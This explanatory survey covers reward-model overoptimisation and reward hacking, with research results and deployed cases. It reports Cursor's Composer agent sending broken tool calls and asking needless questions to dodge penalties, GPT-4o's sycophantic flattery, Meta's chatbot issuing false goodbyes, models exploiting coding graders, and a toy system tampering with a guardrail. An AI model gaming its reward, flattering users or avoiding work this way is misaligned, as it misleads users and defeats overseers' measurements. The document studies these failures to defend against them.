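Heavy tails do not seem to be the main problem in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. The scores of two open models looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. Kwa and colleagues also searched deliberately for high-scoring text, but using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. Experiments have still measured overoptimisation with reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the models'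 errors depend on true value.

### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

The reference model usually predicts how people write, so a policy can stay close to it and still behave unlike people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable system could exploit this difference. If people never do something but the reference model gives it a 1% chance, a policy that matches the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people.

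Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. The argument has four steps:

1. One possible explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever maximises the reward.
2. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 more bits than describing normal behaviour, this explanation starts with about a millionth of the weight of the normal one.
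3. No amount of past data counts against it, because the event has not happened yet.
4. A policy that acts this way after the event therefore costs at most about 14 nats (20 × ln 2) for the rest of its life.

More training data helps very little. Events stop being new once they occur, but the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more complex extremely slowly. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the only actions that would become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the trusted policy is perfect.

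The ideal imitator is far from a real language model, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a model to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence had started, continuing it used almost none of the KL budget. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

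The experiment supports part of the theory. Switching to a simple behavior added KL once, and continuing it added little, so a small average KL per word does not rule out gaming in a long conversation. But the experiment does not show that the best ways of gaming are generally simple, because silence was easy to reach for reasons specific to silence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It uses several plausible models of people, gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. A policy that stays close to this imitator also stays close to what the real people would do, if the plausible models include the right one. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator at scale.

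In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that this kind of approach works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another suggested that past behaviour is probably a good guide to a new situation wherever past rewards are. Someone disagreed, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could hold back superhuman performance.

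A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* defends the KL penalty on different grounds, arguing that if people never learn to give good feedback on complex tasks, staying near existing data remains an important protection against optimising bad feedback. The argument is strongest when the reward is poor and the trusted policy is already useful. Developers sometimes leave the penalty out, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples.

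A better reward model can reduce the need for a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to avoid overrating answers. Policies trained with the ordinary model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained with the pessimistic model did better without it.

### When the system can game the guardrail

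So far, the guardrail in the ten-units example has accurately measured crude gaming. Now suppose the system can also spend effort raising the guardrail reading without helping anyone, for example by hiding the contact form to reduce repeat contacts. Each unit of this tampering raises the guardrail reading by 1 but doesn't change the proxy or the true value.

In the favourable case, subtle gaming adds only 0.5 and the guardrail is allowed to fall by 2. When tampering is also possible, the system gets its highest proxy score, 18, from six units of crude gaming and four of tampering. The guardrail shows a fall of exactly 2, but true value is −6, compared with 6 under the same limit without tampering.

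If hiding one unit of crude gaming takes k units of tampering, the two together earn 3 points for 1 + k units of effort, which beats honest work whenever k is less than 2. A useful limit must therefore also make faking the guardrail take more effort than the gain from gaming justifies. A larger reward for crude gaming makes more tampering worthwhile, which is a reason to prefer signals that the system cannot tamper with.

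A learned guardrail is especially vulnerable to gaming because training may lead the policy to exploit its mistakes, even without deliberate tampering. *IR³* (2026) tries to separate the part of a reward that reflects gaming from the part that reflects good work. One of its methods uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the estimated gaming below a ceiling. The policy can lower the estimate by gaming less or by gaming in ways the estimate misses.

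A limit enforced by a highly accurate detector can still move gaming rather than stop it. Suppose the detector recognises 95 of 100 ways of gaming. If one of the other five scores higher than honest work, a long enough search will tend to find it. Testing the detector on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well it will handle the unusual answers that training favours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the same problem with workers who can manipulate their own performance figures, and conclude that the employer should weaken the incentive until the gain in real work balances the waste. Wang and Huang conjecture that AI systems above some level of capability would go further and degrade the evaluation itself. They partially analyze this threshold but do not prove that it exists.

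### Why A/B tests apply less pressure

A proxy and a guardrail that work for A/B tests can fail in training because training searches much harder. Picking the best of N random candidates gives a simple way to compare the two. The winner's policy differs from the original by:

KL = ln(N) − (N − 1) ÷ N

Choosing the best of 20 candidates gives about 2 nats. Ten nats, the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment, corresponds to choosing the best of about 60,000 candidates, and 20 nats corresponds to choosing the best of more than a billion.

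Suppose one candidate in 10,000 games the proxy very successfully without moving the guardrail. A company that tests 20 versions has a 0.2% chance of including at least one such candidate, while a search over 60,000 has a 99.8% chance. Selecting the highest scorer is then enough to cause trouble, even without training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies reward hacking when a system only picks the highest-scoring of several answers, and proposes lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. Its proofs cover deliberately simplified models.

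Changes designed by people differ from random candidates in ways that mostly help. A designer usually has a reason to expect that a change will be useful, and colleagues can object to a larger "solved" button before anyone tests it. Training has no such filter. Because each update builds on the last, training can also reach behaviour that would almost never turn up in a random sample.

The advantage shrinks as testing becomes more automatic. Bing runs more than 10,000 tests a year. If the changes were random, the chance that a year's tests included at least one such candidate would be about 63%, but Bing's engineers screen out many bad ideas first. A company that lets AI agents propose changes and keep them according to the score would lose some of that screening, and its testing would start to resemble training.

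## Experiments that compare the proxy with a known target

To measure how far a system can optimize a proxy before the results get worse, researchers need a known objective to compare it with. Nobody can measure the true objective in full, so they choose a stand-in and leave it out of the training reward. They train a policy on the proxy, score its behaviour on both measures, and look for the point where the stand-in score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

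### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and scored the chatbot's answers with the gold model.

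Both scores rose at first. After a while the small model's score went on rising and the gold score fell, which they called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

picking the best of n answers: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly real quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 when picking the best of n answers, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. When d reaches 5, the whole gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

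Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues warn against relying on this last result for stronger systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

They also tested the usual KL penalty. For a given distance moved by the policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They suspect that this result is sensitive to the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than picking the best of n did for a similar improvement. Training to a KL of ten nats therefore usually optimizes less than choosing the best of 60,000 answers, which has the same KL.

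The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. The gold model has the same architecture as the models that imitate it, and the experiment treats any mistake it makes about what people want as correct.

### Fresh labels after each round

A company can also retrain its reward model on new ratings as the chatbot changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gold score, if α and β stayed the same in every round.

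In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small chatbot, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In each round they collected labels on the chatbot's latest answers to 1,000 prompts. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the chatbot was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, whereas by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

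Two choices mattered most. Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample. Restarting the chatbot from the original model each time was also safer, because a chatbot that had learned to game an early reward model often failed to recover when Wolf and colleagues continued training it with a better one. Google refits its proxy every five or six months for similar reasons, but a product team cannot easily restart from the version it had before the gaming began.

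### Capping two rewards where they stop helping

If the gold score peaks at a known proxy score, training could aim for that score and go no further. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, an early study on a model that was already small for its time. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards:

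- METEOR measures how closely the line matches what the person really said, allowing for synonyms and phrasing.
- The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts the line in the same category as the real one, such as a question, and 0 otherwise.

The study used an average of six other automatic measures as a stand-in for the true objective. Three measured similarity to the real text, and three measured variety.

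Moskovitz and colleagues found each reward's overoptimisation point by training on that reward alone and noting where the stand-in peaked. But the two rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other. When they fitted a surface showing the stand-in for every combination of the two scores, its highest point was not at the combination of the two separate peaks. Limits that took the correlation into account worked better in training. The main runs used limits of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

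They compared four ways of using these targets:

| Version | What training aims for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Hit both targets, with fixed weights on the misses | Did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Raise both rewards without passing either target | Met the limits, but training was unstable |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward at or above its target | Did well, though intent drifted past its target |
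| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward exactly at its target | Did slightly better than μ-PPO by the end |

ξ-PPO can hold a reward at its target because its multipliers can be negative. Suppose intent is below its target and has a multiplier of 0.8, while METEOR is above its target and has a multiplier of −0.3. Training then pushes intent up and METEOR down. Staying close to the starting model gets a weight of 2 minus the sum of the multipliers, or 1.5. In μ-PPO a multiplier cannot fall below zero, so a reward that has passed its target stops counting but can still be carried upwards by the other one.

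μ-PPO and ξ-PPO favour the policy that reaches the targets with the least change from the starting model's behaviour. If the starting model is reasonably honest, this encourages the system to reach its targets honestly, which a cap alone does not do.

Over five runs each, both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues made the comparison fairer by allowing ten preliminary runs for choosing the fixed weights and ten for finding the overoptimisation points. They then trained ξ-PPO and the fixed-weight version for three times as long, with three runs each, and ξ-PPO was steadier. A fixed weight that suits one length of training can be wrong for another because, unlike a multiplier, it doesn't adjust during training.

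The targets had to be accurate. With targets 10% lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With targets 10% higher, it pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and did worse. For intent, the lower, original and higher targets were 0.43, 0.48 and 0.53.

This result has two limitations. Moskovitz and colleagues picked the six measures so that the stand-in would rise and then fall as training raised either reward, rather than to model what people prefer. The experiment therefore shows what a cap can do when overoptimisation occurs, but not how often it occurs. They also used the same stand-in to set the limits and to judge the results, so it influenced the training even though it was not part of the reward.

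Another version gave the stand-in more influence by checking it repeatedly during a single run and moving the limits towards whatever improved it, which saved a lot of computation. For the support assistant, each check might mean pausing training while people review a few hundred conversations, which is practical occasionally but not after every update.

### The same cap with a learned reward model

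In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO in a more realistic setting, where it performed much worse. They trained Alpaca-7B on a single learned reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the target. To set the cap, they ran ordinary training several times, recorded where the gold score began to fall, and chose the most conservative value.

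The method held the proxy score near the cap, but the gold score kept changing. It also had the least stable answer lengths of all the methods tested. Many different answers can earn the same proxy score, and some are much better than others, so a policy can drift from good answers to bad ones without changing the capped score.

Dai and colleagues trace the problem to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They separated answers made up entirely of familiar choices of words from answers with at least one choice that the reward model's training data gave almost no reason to expect. Then they checked how often the reward model agreed with the gold model about which of two answers was better:

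| Training run | Agreement on familiar answers | Agreement on unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. During ordinary training, the policy produced more and more unfamiliar answers, so the reward model became less reliable as the policy came to depend on it more.

The paper's own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), targets unfamiliar answers directly. If the chatbot picks a token with a probability below 1 in 10,000 under a model of the reward data, training gives that choice the lowest possible value. Familiar choices keep their normal value. The gold score rose throughout training with all three sizes of reward model. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the model with ordinary training beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons halfway through training and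 46.8% at the end. The model trained with BSPO won 57.5% and 61.5%.

This single unfavourable test of the cap is not conclusive. Dai and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own. They used one reward instead of two, replaced the smooth bound on the multiplier with a hard one, and left ξ-PPO out of the test with GPT-4o. But the instability is unsurprising, because multipliers can swing widely within a single run.

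### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A proxy usually looks good because it matches the true objective in ordinary use. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, formalizes this by defining a proxy as a measure that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy normally produces. It also uses this base policy as the benchmark for hacking.

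In one simulation, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is to shorten everyone's journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With normal driving, faster traffic means shorter journeys, but a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the slip roads. This let the motorway traffic flow freely while the cars waiting to join stood still.

The definition leads to a guarantee. With both gains in standard deviations:

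true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, true reward must rise by at least 0.125. If χ² is 1, the formula allows a fall of 0.25.

Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when rare behaviour becomes more common. If the support assistant goes from pestering 10% of customers to pestering 20%, the KL is 0.044 and χ² is 0.11. If it goes from inventing a refund policy in 0.01% of conversations to inventing one in 1%, the KL is slightly lower, at 0.036, but χ² is 0.98.

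The limit's effect also depends on whether it covers only the choice of actions or the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, with every choice looking normal, and still leave the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength the researchers tried. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

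| Test | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

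Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy in every test, and adding the χ² penalty always prevented this. In the glucose test, training with the penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic test, where the proxy ignored the political consequences of lockdowns, it achieved only about 11%. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the base policy, which is safe but misses most of the possible improvement when the base policy is mediocre.

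*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar drawback in coding. Without any protection, a model exploited the automatic grader in 49.8% of its answers when given its training prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploits, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so the penalty also blocked most of the legitimate learning.

### Several reward models instead of one

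Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with five models that shared the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. The invented scores below show three ways to combine them:

| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
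|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Exploits one model's error | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Exploits an error they all share | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Averaging the models' scores can rank an answer that fools a single model above a sound one. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, corrects this. Neither method helps when every model makes the same mistake.

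Coste and colleagues made the test harder by mislabelling a quarter of the training pairs, because human raters disagree about that often. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, and the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered quality.

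*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found some gaming that ensembles could not stop, because all the models made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Dai and colleagues found that ensembles of four models that differed only in their random seeds still suffered from overoptimisation. The same reasoning applies to a company's guardrails. Two surveys that customers answer in the chat window probably share more errors than a survey and a count of phone calls.

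Ensembles also need more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less, such as giving one model several scoring heads or averaging the models' parameters. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, however, ensembles came close to the results of training on all the labels.

### Limits on other signals

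Moskovitz and colleagues found direct evidence for capping the proxy at a point checked against the true objective, although the later test with a learned reward model weakens that evidence. There is less evidence for limiting a different signal, as a guardrail does. A proper test would limit a secondary signal, train on the proxy, and measure gaming on a third signal used for neither, but such tests are harder to find.

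Safe RLHF comes fairly close to such an experiment, but its gains could also come from the new data in each round, and its raters judged the same harm that the constrained score was meant to detect. Its results therefore do not show whether a limit on harm would stop a chatbot from gaming its helpfulness score. Constrained GRPO's driving test measured success by the same kinds of rule-breaking that the method had limited in training.

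Some researchers now use a second model to detect reward hacking during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking, with instructions to consider what the answer does rather than any explanation it includes. This rating is a more direct signal than most guardrails, but testing it still requires another way to find the hacks that the judge misses.

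The experiment closest to the proper test concerns length. Chatbots often raise their scores by writing more, because raters tend to like detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It added a length correction to the training and used GPT-4 to compare the chatbots' answers with answers written by people. The correction changed how quality varied with distance from the starting model, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

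That would be expected if the chatbot had found other ways to satisfy the training objective, though the comparison does not identify them. The correction was also a penalty, and a strict limit might have had a different effect. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on length. A tight limit on distance from the starting point may therefore push a chatbot towards the simplest way of gaming the objective, so a separate guardrail on length would be needed.

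## Deployed systems trained on user signals

A company that trains a product on its users' reactions has no gold model to score the results, so it needs other evidence that a higher reward means better service. Meta, OpenAI, Cursor and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou have described training live systems on such signals. Each company got more of what it rewarded, but the training also caused a change the company did not want.

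### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. The researchers chose hearts for much the same reasons that a company chooses an OEC. Hearts are clearly positive, Meta collects enough of them to train on, and they predict retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

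However, users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, and the most successful version raised this to 0.128%. If the retention analysis also counted hearts per reply, that rise would be expected to increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if hearts themselves made people stay.

Meta trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those ten directly to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show how well the score would predict hearts for a version trained to raise it.

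Han and colleagues then trained three versions with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and different weights on predicted hearts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
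| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users, but the 95% interval for the moderate version's gain is still wide, from 0.7% to 18.7%, because so few replies get a heart.

The aggressive version said goodbye to people who were not leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered with a farewell each time. People often give a heart as they end a chat, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Those replies mostly came when the conversation was ending anyway, but the reward model learned to score farewells highly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

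The goodbyes account for little of the 28%. If replies containing "bye" still earned twice the average number of hearts, an extra 2.1% of such replies would raise the total by about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Whether cheerfulness counts as gaming depends on what users wanted from the chatbot. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

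### Why the helpfulness and safety scores missed the habit

The safety model checked for harmful replies, and an unnecessary goodbye is harmless. Safety violations were about as common in the aggressive version as in the moderate one, where Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming.

Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scoring model learned from comparisons between replies, so its zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for such models, a gap of 0.25 points means raters would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Many small faults could produce that gap, and the average doesn't show that one of them is saying goodbye too early.

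During training, the helpfulness model scored only replies to instructions and reasoning problems, while the heart model scored only replies to prompts from ordinary use. A premature goodbye in a casual chat could therefore get a high heart score without being scored for helpfulness.

The reward gave weights to helpfulness and safety but set no minimum for them, so a large enough gain in hearts could offset a loss in either. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. They expect the helpfulness model to penalize repeated goodbyes but not a goodbye when the user is leaving, though they did not test this. Their suggestion would require the helpfulness model and the heart model to score the same replies. It would also work only if the remaining ways of gaming the reward earned fewer hearts than good answers did.

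Han and colleagues found the habit by reading replies, then counted how often "bye" appeared. They compared the three versions to choose the weight on hearts, and judged the moderate version a healthy balance. That version also nearly tripled the rate of "bye", but without the repetition.

### A thumbs-up signal and ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, for all users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

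Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose flattery lowers the model's reward by 0.25 points overall, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.1 points. With any one change, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.15 points, but with all three it raises the reward by 0.05 points, so training starts to favour it.

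OpenAI's test results before launch looked good because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Its A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The thumbs ratings had also supplied the new training signal, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well on them.

Usage data also favoured the version OpenAI chose, although usage should have been a more independent measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that this version stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. Retention is the long-term outcome that Meta wanted hearts to predict. In OpenAI's case, retention rose, at least in the short run, with the behaviour the company had to withdraw. Keeping a measure out of training does not protect against a harm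 that also improves the measure.

OpenAI writes that some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts say OpenAI launched the model because its metrics were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

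Users complained at once, and within two days OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They describe such cases throughout that spring and summer, so the April update, which lasted four days, cannot explain them all.

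OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, try an optional early test phase, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results are good. Testers' impressions can therefore work somewhat like a guardrail metric, although they are not quantified.

The incentive behind the episode remains. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. GPT-5, released that August, flattered people less, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the new model was not connecting with users. His message was linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5%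 by the end of the year.

### Cursor's coding agent and the tasks it avoided

Cursor, which makes a code editor, began with a simpler signal. Its autocomplete model suggests code that the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

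0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed for the same amount of coding (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from dropping unwanted ones. The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion, which should discourage the model from offering only tiny, safe ones.

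In autocomplete, earning zero for doing nothing is the intended design. It became a loophole in Composer, Cursor's agent for larger programming jobs. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described retraining Composer on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. They report two ways in which the agent gamed the reward:

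- **Broken tool calls.** Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally dropped examples with an invalid call from the training data. Composer learned to send a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the agent has a 30% chance of success. Trying earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call costs nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so that trying became the better choice.
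- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward ever made another question a bad idea. Left alone, the agent's rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor's monitoring caught the decline, and the team changed the reward.

Each new version also has to pass a set of tests before release, including Cursor's own benchmark of programming tasks. These tests guard against a general loss of skill, but they would catch the unnecessary questions only if they penalised an agent for asking when it should edit.

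In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. An agent could also raise the share of edits that stay by avoiding risky edits and making only easy ones. Teams should therefore report the edit rate alongside this share, just as they should report a ratio's numerator and denominator.

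Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with when real users supply it, because people trying to finish their work notice when the agent cheats. Their two cases give this only partial support. Users had no influence on the broken calls because Cursor discarded those examples, and Cursor discovered the questions from a chart of the edit rate. ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery. The argument is stronger for code, which visibly works or fails, than for conversation. The account of both Cursor cases is also the company's own, and it omits how common either habit became and how long it lasted.

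Cursor watches its main training runs in a similar way. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times gave up its other tools and used only the terminal. The team adds rewards or penalties when it sees such habits, including a penalty for writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

### Video recommenders with constraints

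Meta and OpenAI combined their signals with weights, while Kuaishou set up its recommender as a constrained Markov decision process. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) makes total watch time the goal and requires other reactions, such as shares and comments, to stay above minimum levels.

Every view produces a watch time, but in a public dataset of short-video viewing, people commented on only 0.24% of views. A single critic that predicts the sum of all the signals learns mostly about watch time, so Cai and colleagues gave each signal its own critic. They first trained a policy to maximise reactions alone, then trained a second policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first, as measured by KL divergence.

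The live test compared three policies with the platform's existing model:

| Training | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time and reactions in one reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Reactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method had the best watch time and kept most of the gain in shares, and the platform adopted it. Comments fell, but by less than the 1% that Cai and colleagues treat as significant. The constraint is soft because the method uses one fixed multiplier to stay near a policy that earns many reactions, and does not enforce the minimum levels in the formal problem.

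The single-reward method is based on Tessler and colleagues' learned multiplier, but Cai and colleagues describe its multipliers as set in advance. If they were, the method's poor result is evidence against fixed weights more than against learned multipliers. The live test also lasted only a day and measured the same kinds of signal used in training, so it could not show whether people were better off.

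The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou model that generates recommendations directly and is rewarded based on viewing time. To avoid favouring long videos, the reward compares each viewing time with the same user's times on videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter receive +1, those marked "dislike" receive −1 and all others receive 0. In the main test, the new model handled only part of the treatment group's traffic, and every reported measure improved.

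Kuaishou also served 1% of its traffic entirely with the new model. On the main app, comments rose by 29% and likes by 15%, but views of new videos fell by 44.7%. They fell by 36.7% on the app's lighter version. Nothing in the reward protected videos without a track record, so the drop reflects an omission in the reward more than gaming of it. A platform that stops showing new videos will still eventually discourage the people who make them. A one-week test on viewers would not show that cost, and the first set of results had not included views of new videos.

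Training on user feedback replaces a reward model's predictions with real behaviour, which removes prediction errors. Kuaishou's researchers expected this to avoid reward hacking, but viewing time still differs from what the platform needs.

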